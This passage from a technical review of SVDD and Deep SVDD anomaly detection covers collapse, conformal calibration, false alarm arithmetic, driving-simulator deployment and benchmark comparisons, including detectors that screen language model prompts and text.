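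Kernel SVDD can outperform Deep SVDD on such data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared the two on three data sets with 21 to 30 measurements per example. Deep SVDD had average AUROCs of 0.670, 0.839 and 0.645, and kernel SVDD had 0.751, 0.898 and 0.905. But the results for kernel methods depended heavily on their settings. On MNIST, in the same comparison, the one-class SVM scored 0.955 and SVDD scored 0.760, although the two methods are equivalent with a Gaussian kernel.

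### Sparse regions and useless features

In principle, a neural network can solve the problem of sparse regions, because it can map a rare group of normal inputs to the same place as a common one. But doing so barely lowers the training loss. In the example of a motor with 980 idle and 20 full-load recordings, suppose the full-load recordings lie at a squared distance of 4 from the centre. Moving all of them to the centre would lower the average loss by 0.08, which is less than the 0.098 from reducing the squared distance of every idle recording by 0.1.

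The soft-boundary version can also leave all 20 outside at ν = 0.05. This is consistent with the face experiments in an earlier section, where Deep SVDD flagged men more often after training mostly on women.

Scoring an input by its average distance to its nearest training examples avoids using a single centre, so the input only has to resemble a few training examples to count as normal. Like the multi-sphere methods described earlier, this helps when the normal data form several groups. A normal input can still get a high score if there are only one or two training examples of its kind, because the average then includes distances to other kinds.

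Learning the features with a neural network does not reliably remove the useless ones either. Goyal and colleagues generated 1,024 normal points with ten features, of which the first two followed a sine wave and the other eight were noise. Deep SVDD, the one-class SVM and DROCC all drew inaccurate boundaries. A version of DROCC that also trained on labelled negative examples learned to ignore the noise features.

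Even good pretrained features need a suitable distance. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, scored MVTec images in three ways, using the same features from a fixed network:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 0.829 |
| Distance after scaling each feature to a variance of 1 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 |

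The Mahalanobis distance scales every direction to a variance of 1, including directions that combine several features. The first score corresponds to a sphere around the mean. As in the earlier calculation, rescaling makes a large difference. Rippel and colleagues had too few images to estimate the covariance matrix reliably, so they blended the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the result invertible.

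### Empty space inside the sphere

Deep SVDD pulls the normal data towards the centre but does not make them fill the sphere. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, trained it on thyroid measurements, plotted the outputs in two dimensions and found that much of the circle was empty. An unfamiliar input that lands in an empty part gets a low anomaly score, although no normal data lie near it. Shrinking the circle would exclude many normal points.

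This can easily happen when the outputs vary much more in one direction than in the others. If they fill an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, 90% of the surrounding circle is empty. In three dimensions, a needle-shaped ellipsoid with the same proportions leaves 99% of the surrounding sphere empty.

Xiao and colleagues instead train the network to map the normal data to a simple, known distribution, such as a uniform one inside a sphere. They also train a second network to reconstruct the original inputs from the first network's outputs. Without the reconstruction requirement, the first network could produce the desired distribution while losing the information that distinguishes normal from abnormal data.

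Yang and colleagues list the main defects of Deep SVDD as collapse, a centre and radius set by rules of thumb, and a lack of interpretability. Their criticism of the radius is too strong for the soft-boundary version, because the usual percentile is the optimal radius for a given network. Changing the radius also does not change the AUROC. The centre is more arbitrary, although Ruff and colleagues reported similar results with other centres.

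In Yang and colleagues' own method, the centre and radius are weights of the network's last layer and change during training. They avoid collapse by also training the network to place 10% of the abnormal data outside the sphere. The method's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.834, but it cannot be used when only normal data is available.

### Losing the feature that matters

Training for compactness can make a detector worse long before it collapses. Suppose a motor's normal temperature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, in suitable units, and its vibration has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The two are independent. A network without biases computes

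φ = w₁ × temperature + w₂ × vibration,

and training moves φ towards a centre of 1. The best weights are 0.98 for temperature and 0.0098 for vibration, because temperature is the steadier of the two.

Now a bearing fails and raises the vibration by five standard deviations. The output changes by only 0.05, about half its normal standard deviation, so the AUROC for this fault is about 0.52. A plain sphere fitted to the two standardised features would have an AUROC above 0.99.

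The network has not collapsed and still responds well to changes in temperature, but the detector now almost ignores vibration. No test on normal data will reveal this, and the user can still set the threshold to a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Adding outputs to a linear network would not help, because each output solves the same problem up to a constant factor, so they would all be multiples of the same combination. A deeper network could keep more information, but this objective does not reward it for doing so.

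Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, call the missing requirement descriptiveness, meaning that different classes should get different features. When they adjusted a pretrained network using only photographs of normal chairs, it mapped normal and abnormal chairs to the same point.

Reiss and colleagues followed the process while training on one class of CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. All the images moved towards the centre. The unfamiliar images first moved farther away relative to the normal ones and then came closer, and the AUROC rose and fell with this gap. The best time to stop is therefore partway through training, but finding it directly requires labelled anomalies. Reiss and colleagues either stopped after a fixed number of passes, 15 for CIFAR-10, or saved several versions of the network and used the one that made each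 new input look most unusual. They also found that Deep SVDD's training did no better than scaling every direction of the starting features to a variance of 1.

Rippel and colleagues offer a possible reason why good features are hard to learn from normal data alone. In their pretrained features, the directions in which normal images varied least were the most useful for detecting defects. Training a network only on undamaged cables, for example, does little to make it learn a feature that marks cuts, since that feature would barely vary in the training images. ImageNet classes differ in so many ways that a network trained on them may learn such a feature anyway.

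Several methods therefore limit how much information the network can lose. Perera and Patel train the network to classify a separate set of labelled images at the same time. Reiss and colleagues penalise changes to the weights that matter most for ImageNet, and Gui and colleagues keep the adjusted features close to the originals. These methods preserve information that was useful for the earlier task, but it may not help detect a new kind of fault. Leaving the pretrained features unchanged is often reasonable, since Gui and colleagues' adjustment raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on MVTec.

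## Using the detector beside a deployed model

A detector that runs beside another model must turn a score into a decision about each input, often within milliseconds. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this setup on an automatic emergency brake in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and another sets the braking force. A Deep SVDD network checks the same images.

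Each camera frame goes through five steps:

1. The frame enters both the distance-estimating network and the Deep SVDD network.
2. Deep SVDD computes the squared distance between the frame's features and the fixed centre.
3. The software compares that distance with those of 2,040 normal frames that played no part in training.
4. It combines the comparisons for the last few frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.
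5. The alarm allows a switch to another controller or to human supervision.

Deep SVDD starts from the raw image here and computes its own features. An engineer could save time by scoring a hidden layer that the deployed model already computes. But a network trained to estimate distances may discard information that doesn't help with that task, and an unfamiliar input may differ from familiar ones only in that information. Text systems often score embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a general-purpose network uses to represent a text. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, cite evidence that these networks detect unfamiliar text better before anyone fine-tunes them for a task, because fine-tuning breaks up the clusters that texts on one subject form.

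The right response to a flag depends on the application. A classifier can abstain. A bank can ask an employee to review a suspicious payment and perhaps call the customer. A self-driving car at 90 km/h can't stop producing outputs, so it needs a fallback that works in the conditions that triggered the flag.

### Turning a score into a p-value

The threshold comes from normal data kept out of training, called the calibration set. If a higher score means more unusual and there are n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input is

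p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p is at most a chosen threshold, such as 0.05. With 99 calibration inputs, it flags the input if no more than four of them score at least as high.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of arrival for the new normal input and the calibration inputs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands among the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any scoring method. A detector that scored inputs at random would also have a false alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar inputs.

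Because the method needs only scores, an engineer can add it to a detector that is already running. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a software package that does this without retraining the detector.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on controllers for unfamiliar conditions, gives the spread around it. If the threshold is the Kth-smallest calibration score, the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts follows a Beta distribution with parameters K and n + 1 − K. For a target of 5%, this gives:

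| Calibration inputs | Smallest possible p-value | Range of the actual false alarm rate in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, the p-value can never fall to 0.05, so the detector flags nothing at that threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with small calibration sets, one user's results can be far from the average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes users with "unlucky" calibration data, whose results can be wrong on every batch they test. The paper's method raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but the detector then catches fewer outliers.

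### A guarantee for the average input

A detector calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate can still reject a much larger share of the normal points in one group. Suppose a motor runs at full load 10% of the time, and the detector rejects half of the normal full-load recordings and none of the others. Its overall false alarm rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%. SVDD is likely to produce this kind of imbalance because it tends to reject normal points in sparse regions first. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (2026) makes the related point that ordinary observations can dominate an overall guarantee.

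One solution is to calibrate each group separately. The procedure in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sorts the calibration scores by group and compares each new input only with its own group's scores. This works for the motor if a sensor records the load and the engineer has enough full-load recordings. But raising the full-load threshold to accept more normal recordings also lets more full-load faults through.

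*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that overlap and groups whose membership the user knows only as a probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, drop fixed groups and use a kernel to give more weight to data resembling the new input. They look for unusual relationships, such as too much vibration for a given speed. They still have to choose a kernel width, but they select it from the data in a way that preserves their guarantee on false flags.

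### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a detector checks a million inputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unfamiliar. If it catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones, it raises 900 true flags and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are true. Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
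|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The lower rows are optimistic, since a stricter threshold normally catches fewer unfamiliar inputs. The last row also requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs, because a smaller set can't produce a p-value as low as 0.0001.

When inputs arrive in batches, the user can limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m inputs from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m. It flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, and on average no more than a share α of the flags are false. Bates and colleagues proved that this bound also holds for conformal p-values, which are not independent because they all use the same calibration set.

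Hennhöfer and colleagues tested the procedure on the Shuttle data with 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 20%. Their detector, which was not SVDD, caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. With the same settings, the procedure would usually flag nothing among the million inputs above. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure would flag inputs with that value only if about 5,000 of them shared it. Only about 2,000 inputs would have that value, and half of those would be normal. With about 4,500 calibration inputs, the procedure could start to flag inputs if the detector still caught 90% of the unfamiliar ones at such a strict threshold.

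### Rain and painted lines

A camera that takes 20 frames a second makes the problem worse. With a threshold of 0.05 on each frame, the emergency brake would raise a false alarm about once a second. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the p-values of the last N frames into

M = ∫₀¹ Πᵢ (ε pᵢ^(ε−1)) dε,

which becomes large only when many of the p-values are small. For N = 10, one of their thresholds on the logarithm of M was 14. Taking natural logarithms, ten p-values of 0.5 give −1.6, ten of 0.05 give 7.7, and ten of 0.01 give 19. Only the last sequence would set off the alarm.

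Their p-value formula omits the two 1s, so a frame that scores above the whole calibration set has a p-value of exactly zero. M then becomes infinite, and a single odd frame can raise the alarm unless the software sets a minimum p-value. With the 1s included, that frame's p-value would be 1/2,041, and if the other nine p-values were 0.5, the logarithm of M would be only −0.2.

The networks trained on 8,160 images with little or no rain, from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In one test run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres, compared with about half a metre in ordinary tests, and the car hit the vehicle in front. Cai and Koutsoukos then simulated 108 runs within the training range and 92 that went beyond it. With N = 10 and a threshold of 14, Deep SVDD detected all 92 and raised no false alarms. The alarm came an average of 17.8 frames, or 0.89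 seconds, after the rain passed 20, and a car at 90 km/h travels 22 metres in that time.

These are good results, but 108 runs of about seven seconds each add up to less than 13 minutes of normal driving, which is far too little to estimate how often false alarms would occur over months on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by a search that aimed for a short delay. They also stopped each simulation when the alarm sounded, so they didn't test whether a fallback controller could have taken over in time.

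Deep SVDD was the faster of the two detectors tested. It took about 2.2 ms per frame, less than the 3.9 ms of the distance-estimating network. The other detector, a variational autoencoder, reconstructs each image several times and measures the error. Ten reconstructions took 37 ms, and twenty took 75 ms, which is longer than the 50 ms between frames.

In a second experiment, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The other 36 alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar images, since the training images had no such lines, but the car didn't crash. A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure whether the deployed model will fail on them. If the fallback is to stop the car, each of those 36 alarms would cause an unnecessary stop.

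### Machine-written text as the normal class

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses Deep SVDD to distinguish human writing from language model output. It treats machine-written text as the normal class because that text is fairly uniform, while human writing varies widely. The detector labels a text as human if its embedding lies far from the sphere's centre.

Zeng and colleagues' main data set has text from 27 language models alongside human writing on ten subjects. They count machine text as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of human texts that the detector misclassifies as machine-written when its threshold is set to accept 95% of machine-written texts.

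| Training | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Sphere around human text | 79.1% |
| Sphere around machine text | 33.7% |
| Sphere around machine text, plus a contrastive loss | 8.9% |

The first two rows support the choice of normal class. The contrastive loss pulls texts of the same origin together and pushes texts of different origins apart, so it uses labelled human texts in training, and the best result doesn't come from one-class learning alone.

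Suppose a school uses the best version of the detector on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. The detector flags 95 of those as machine-written, but also flags 80 of the 900 essays that students wrote, so 46% of the flagged essays are students' own work. Zeng and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the result alone, especially in academic settings.

Language models change quickly, so this is a useful test of what happens when the normal class changes. When the test texts came from models missing from the training data, the FPR95 rose to 25.8%. Calculating that figure requires resetting the threshold to accept 95% of the new models' output. A school that kept its old threshold might instead see more machine-written essays pass as human. But in another test, a detector trained on older models perfectly separated news summaries written by GPT-4o from human ones.

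### Screening a language model's prompts and answers

Ganguly and colleagues apply a similar idea to language model safety with T3, a system that learns what acceptable prompts look like, mostly from about 40,000 ordinary requests, and flags unusual ones as potentially harmful. Three networks each turn a prompt into an embedding, and for each embedding T3 computes four numbers that describe how the prompt sits among its nearest neighbours. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM then scores these twelve numbers. Because the one-class SVM uses a Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to SVDD applied to the neighbourhood measurements rather than to the prompts themselves.

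T3's FPR95 is the share of safe prompts it flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. With the one-class SVM, it was 2.0% on OffensEval, a set of offensive messages, and 45% on JailbreakBench, which contains harmful requests. Even at 2.0%, if 0.1% of a million prompts were harmful, T3 would correctly flag 950 prompts and wrongly flag about 20,000.

T3 can also check an answer while a language model is writing it, and stop the answer as soon as it flags it. Ganguly and colleagues built this into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and checked the text every 20 tokens, or word fragments. The checks added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. No one reviews these flags, so every false flag cuts off a legitimate answer.

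Two of the four neighbourhood measurements may work much less well in daily use than on benchmarks. Both count the stored safe prompts inside a ball around the new prompt that just reaches its kth nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts, which are often close to one another, so the ball around a harmful prompt is small and contains few safe prompts. If a single harmful prompt arrives among safe ones, its neighbours are all safe. The ball must then be large enough to reach k of them, so it contains about as many stored safe prompts as the ball around an ordinary prompt would.

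Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 with and without the two measurements that depend on the other prompts under test. On four benchmarks, the FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measurements, and between 21% and 35% without those two. For rare attacks in ordinary traffic, the higher figures are probably the better guide. The vLLM experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show which range applies.

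### When the inputs no longer match

From its first day in use, a detector can receive data that differs from its training data. In *Automated novelty detection in the WISE survey with one-class support vector machines*, Solarz, Bilicki and colleagues (2017) trained a one-class SVM on stars, galaxies and quasars that another survey had identified. It accepted 99.98% of the known objects they had held out of training. They then applied it to 237 million objects from WISE, an infrared space telescope. It flagged 642,353 of them, compared with the roughly 47,000 expected if they had resembled the known objects.

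Some of these were the discoveries Solarz and colleagues wanted, including a group of very red objects that are probably quasars hidden by dust. But 90% of the flagged sources lay within 15 degrees of the plane of our galaxy, where stars are so crowded that the telescope often merges neighbours and records false brightnesses. These readings were unusual, so it was correct to flag them, but the astronomers then had to separate the artefacts from the discoveries, starting with the objects' colours.

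More often the mismatch develops gradually. Suppose a feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector accepts values from −1.96 to 1.96. If the mean of normal inputs moves to 1, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 17%. The rate measured on the calibration set is still 5%, because that set comes from the old distribution.

Retraining the detector on the inputs it has accepted gives it a biased sample, because the sample excludes the rejected values above 1.96 that would have shown how normal use had shifted. In this example, the accepted inputs have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so a new detector that accepts everything within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean covers −0.8 to 2.2. It still rejects 14.5% of normal inputs.

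Retraining a detector only on the inputs it accepted shrinks its boundary, even if the normal inputs haven't changed. Suppose an engineer does this every month and sets each threshold to accept 95% of the training inputs. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same, the second detector accepts 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of normal inputs. The tenth accepts about 60%, so its false alarm rate is about 40%. The engineer still measures a false alarm rate of 5% each month, because the calibration uses only inputs that the previous detector accepted.

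Retraining on everything, flagged or not, has the opposite problem. Readings from a slowly wearing bearing would enter the training data month by month, and the detector would learn to accept them. T3 did no better than chance on a set of dialogues whose "safe" examples already contained abusive language, which shows how much clean data matters.

The p-values give some warning of drift. As long as normal use stays the same, they spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a growing share of small ones means that something has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe running totals, built on the same principle as M, that detect such changes. But successive readings from one machine resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. Cai and Koutsoukos note that M would keep growing even in normal driving if it covered the whole journey, so they use a short window. A run of small p-values also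 looks the same whether customers have started using a product differently or a fault is spreading.

A reviewer therefore has to check a random sample of the flagged inputs. Those that turn out to be normal can go back into the training and calibration sets, so that the boundary follows normal use. If the reviewer checks one flag in 50, each of these inputs should count 50 times to make up for the unchecked ones. The review also gives an up-to-date estimate of the false alarm rate, but almost no information about misses, which are among the accepted inputs. In the example of a million inputs, the detector wrongly accepts 100, about one in every 9,500 accepted inputs, so a reviewer who also checked 200 accepted inputs a month would usually go years without finding one.

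## Where these detectors fail in tests

The one-class SVM and Deep SVDD usually rank in the lower half of large comparisons of anomaly detectors. Kernel SVDD seldom appears in them, but its results should match the one-class SVM's when both use the same Gaussian kernel and settings. Many of the newest tests use other detectors that also measure distance from normal data, and their failures apply to SVDD only where the same cause affects it.

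### Rankings on tables of measurements

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 data sets, covering subjects from disease diagnosis to financial fraud. The tests used default settings and left the anomalies in the training data. In the median data set, 5% of the examples were anomalies. No detector was reliably better than the others, but Deep SVDD did surprisingly badly. On the 47 data sets that are ordinary tables of measurements, the published AUROCs average 0.70 for the one-class SVM and 0.54 for Deep SVDD, which is barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

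In October 2026, Bershtman and Cohen compared 18 methods on the same 47 data sets in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*. They trained each method twice, once on contaminated data and once on normal data alone, the situation SVDD was designed for.

| Method | AUROC, contaminated training data | AUROC, normal training data only |
|---|---|---|
| FOCUS (their own method) | 0.800 | 0.859 |
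| Isolation forest | 0.764 | 0.796 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.739 | 0.851 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| One-class SVM | 0.701 | 0.756 |

(An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how few splits it takes to separate an input from the rest.)

Scoring by distance to the nearest training examples beats both one-class methods by about 0.1 when the training data is clean, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 when it is contaminated. An anomaly in the training set makes a nearest-neighbour detector score similar anomalies as normal, but it usually has less influence on a centre computed from all the data.

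FOCUS borrows from Deep SVDD by briefly training a network, already pretrained on artificial tables, to pull the normal data towards a fixed centre. It then scores inputs by their nearest neighbours. The extra training added only 0.007 to the AUROC on clean data, which was 0.852 without it.

Default settings may understate the performance of methods that depend heavily on tuning, and Deep SVDD's two results support this objection. Its average on contaminated data was 0.54 in 2022 and 0.71 in 2026, while the one-class SVM stayed at 0.70. Bershtman and Cohen also corrected a fault in the original software, which duplicated examples from the twelve smallest data sets before splitting them, so most of the test examples in those sets also appeared in the training set. But even perfect scores on those twelve would have raised Deep SVDD's average by only 0.12, so some of the improvement must come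 from other changes, such as the network's settings or the scaling of the features.

In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) averaged each classical method's results over a grid of settings to reduce the influence of any single one. They used 2,446 data sets and trained only on normal examples. The one-class SVM had a mean rank of 8.15 among 14 methods, compared with 6.68 for nearest neighbours and 4.88 for an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures. The averages include poor settings, so they don't show how well a carefully tuned one-class SVM would do. The study did not test Deep SVDD.

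Ding and colleagues also question how representative the older benchmark is. Its anomalies mostly stand out in many features at once, as if from added Gaussian noise, which favours nearest-neighbour methods. Nearly half of its data sets have fewer than 20 features. On their larger collection, the isolation forest ranked below the one-class SVM, the reverse of the order in the table above.

Tuning usually needs labelled anomalies, and an engineer who has them could train on them instead. Han and colleagues found that with labels for just 1% of the anomalies, most methods designed for partly labelled data beat the best unsupervised detector. The untuned results are therefore more relevant for a user with only normal data, even if they understate how well the method can perform.

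The kind of anomaly also affects the ranking. Han and colleagues planted artificial anomalies of four kinds in the data:

- Local anomalies came from the same clusters as the normal data, but with five times the variance.
- Global anomalies were spread evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the normal data.
- Dependency anomalies had ordinary values in each feature but lacked the usual relationships between features.
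- Clustered anomalies formed groups around a mean five times that of the normal data.

The one-class SVM was the best unsupervised detector for clustered anomalies. Anomalies in a cluster have one another as close neighbours, which causes errors in detectors that rely on neighbours but has less effect on one that measures distance from a centre. The one-class SVM was not the best on the other three kinds of anomaly. On those, the best unsupervised detectors beat most methods that had labels for some of the anomalies, so knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can be at least as useful as having a few labels.

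### New categories and new domains

Detectors usually flag an input from a different domain more easily than a new category within the same domain. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) measured the difference with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The "near" test sets show objects that resemble ImageNet's but belong to none of its 1,000 classes, while the "far" sets include close-ups of textures. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for Deep SVDD, applying it to the features of a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles and then testing it on other kinds of text.

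In both papers, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal ones.

| Detector | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zöngür and colleagues' detector | Near photographs | 0.842 | 52.6% |
| Zöngür and colleagues' detector | Far photographs | 0.970 | 14.3% |
| Deep SVDD | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.758 | 74.2% |
| Deep SVDD | News from 38 publications | 0.914 | 36.1% |
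| Deep SVDD | Reddit posts | 0.997 | 0.4% |
| Deep SVDD | Chat dialogues | 0.996 | 0.7% |

Deep SVDD caught almost every chat dialogue but missed three quarters of the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

One reason is that a new domain tends to change many features, while a new category may change only a few. In the section on dimension, a plain sphere had an AUROC of 0.87 when unfamiliar inputs differed by half a standard deviation in each of 100 features. If they differ by that amount in only ten features, the same formula gives 0.55. Kernel SVDD has this problem too, because the problem lies in the distances themselves.

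Zöngür and colleagues found another reason, which applies only to features from a trained classifier. The last layer of their network turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on the scores. Training therefore changes the features little along these directions, which continue to reflect general properties of the image, such as its texture.

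To test this, they divided the feature space into directions with a strong influence on the class scores and directions with a weak one or none. They then scored each photograph by its similarity to training photographs:

| Directions used | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Strong influence | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| All | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Weak or no influence | 0.675 | 0.927 |

The directions that the classifier mostly ignores are the best for detecting far inputs but the worst for near ones. A new breed of dog, for example, has much the same general image properties as the familiar breeds. The full detector therefore combines similarity in these directions with a measure of the classifier's confidence that uses only the influential directions. It still accepts more than half of the near photographs, but fewer than the 65.7% accepted using the classifier's plain confidence.

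### Evidence lost by averaging a text

A language model represents a text as a list of embeddings, one per token. Many detectors average these into a single point, which can hide what is unusual about the text. Suppose each text has two tokens, with embeddings close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in normal texts and close to (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't separate them.

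AP-OOD, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, it weights each token embedding z in proportion to exp(β w·z), where β controls how strongly the weighting favours tokens that point along w. It then compares w·z̄, where z̄ is the weighted average, with the corresponding value for the whole training set. The final score is the sum of the squared differences over many such directions.

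With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of the normal text get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so w·z̄ is 1.93. The two tokens of the unfamiliar text get equal weights, so w·z̄ is 0 and the detector can separate the texts. At β = 0, all tokens get equal weight, and the method can do no better than the Mahalanobis distance between plain averages.

AP-OOD learns the directions from normal texts by making the squared differences small. Setting every w to zero would make these differences zero, much like the collapse of Deep SVDD, so the loss also contains a term that becomes infinite as w approaches zero.

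The improvement was large for summarisation and small for translation. The table gives FPR95 averaged over four collections of unfamiliar text for summarisation and eight for translation. "Inputs" means the detector scored the text given to the language model, and "outputs" means it scored the text the model generated.

| Method | Summarisation, inputs | Translation, inputs | Translation, outputs |
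|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60.56% | 80.27% | 81.10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.69% | 80.49% | 84.28% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.84% | 83.12% | 85.74% |
| Perplexity | Not applicable | Not applicable | 77.08% |
| AP-OOD | 4.67% | 75.25% | 70.37% |

(Perplexity measures how improbable the language model finds its own output.)

Hofmann and colleagues report these results as a reduction from 27.84% to 4.67% for summarisation and from 77.08% to 70.37% for translation. The summarisation baseline is Deep SVDD on inputs and the translation baseline is perplexity on outputs, so the two reductions do not compare AP-OOD with the same method. The summarisation gain comes almost entirely from the two news collections, because the other two left almost no room for improvement. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share wrongly accepted fell from 74.2% with Deep SVDD to 12.9% with AP-OOD.

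In translation, even the best detector accepts 70% of unfamiliar texts. Deep SVDD's results vary widely with the source of the text. When applied to inputs, it accepted 46% of texts about information technology but 99% of articles in a 2014 news collection, where its AUROC was 0.47. That collection was released for the same translation competition as the training data, so some users might not want the detector to flag it.

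Perplexity beat Deep SVDD on translation but did much worse on summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to how many good answers each task allows. A sentence has relatively few correct translations, so a model's uncertainty suggests something is wrong. But an article has many acceptable summaries, so the model can be uncertain about which to write even when the article is familiar.

### Scores that point the wrong way

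A detector can also rank unfamiliar inputs as more normal than the normal ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found this in several tests on text. The detector measured distance from a single centre, as SVDD and Deep SVDD do, but was a different method.

Nine numbers summarise how the internal representation of each text changes from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Saghir estimated the mean and covariance of these numbers from 200 to 250 normal texts and scored each text by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

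The comparison also had to control for length, because unfamiliar texts are often much longer or shorter than normal ones. Saghir sorted the texts into bands by length and took equal numbers of normal and unfamiliar texts from each band. Another detector in the study had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam before this matching and 0.530 after it, so it had mostly been detecting length.

With lengths matched, the distance score worked for spam and for jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a language model's safety rules, but it tended to rank toxic messages and hate speech as less unusual than normal text. The nine features were still informative. A linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 on new hate speech, compared with 0.444 for the distance score.

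This happens because a group's average squared distance from the normal mean equals the squared distance between the group's centre and that mean, plus the group's spread around its centre. The table shows how much larger or smaller each of these two parts was for unfamiliar texts than for normal ones.

| Unfamiliar texts | Difference due to centre | Difference due to spread | Total difference | AUROC |
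|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreak prompts | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

In all four cases, the centre of the unfamiliar group is farther from the normal mean than the centre of the normal test texts. But toxic messages and hate speech vary less than normal texts, and this outweighs the small shift of their centres.

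Saghir then moved the unfamiliar points towards or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the normal texts. For hate speech, this raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. For spam, whose larger spread had been helping the detector, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The results support the explanation, but the adjustment can't be used to correct the detector because it requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar.

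The held-out result for toxic messages could be due to chance. Two other tests, with features and scoring fixed before Saghir processed the test texts, give firmer evidence of performance below chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.467 for toxic comments (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487) and 0.435 for ironic tweets (0.396 to 0.474), though an earlier run on the comments had been inconclusive. Of ten other sets of results checked, five were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The largest language model in the study had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

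The same calculation applies to any score that grows with distance from one centre, and the spoken letters in the section on dimension were probably a similar case. But Deep SVDD learns its own features, so a group that is tightly packed in Saghir's nine numbers may not be tightly packed in the learned features.

Reversing the score would improve the ranking for hate speech but worsen it for spam. A user with only normal texts cannot tell whether to reverse it. When Saghir used labelled examples to choose the direction for each task, the average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.575 to 0.625.

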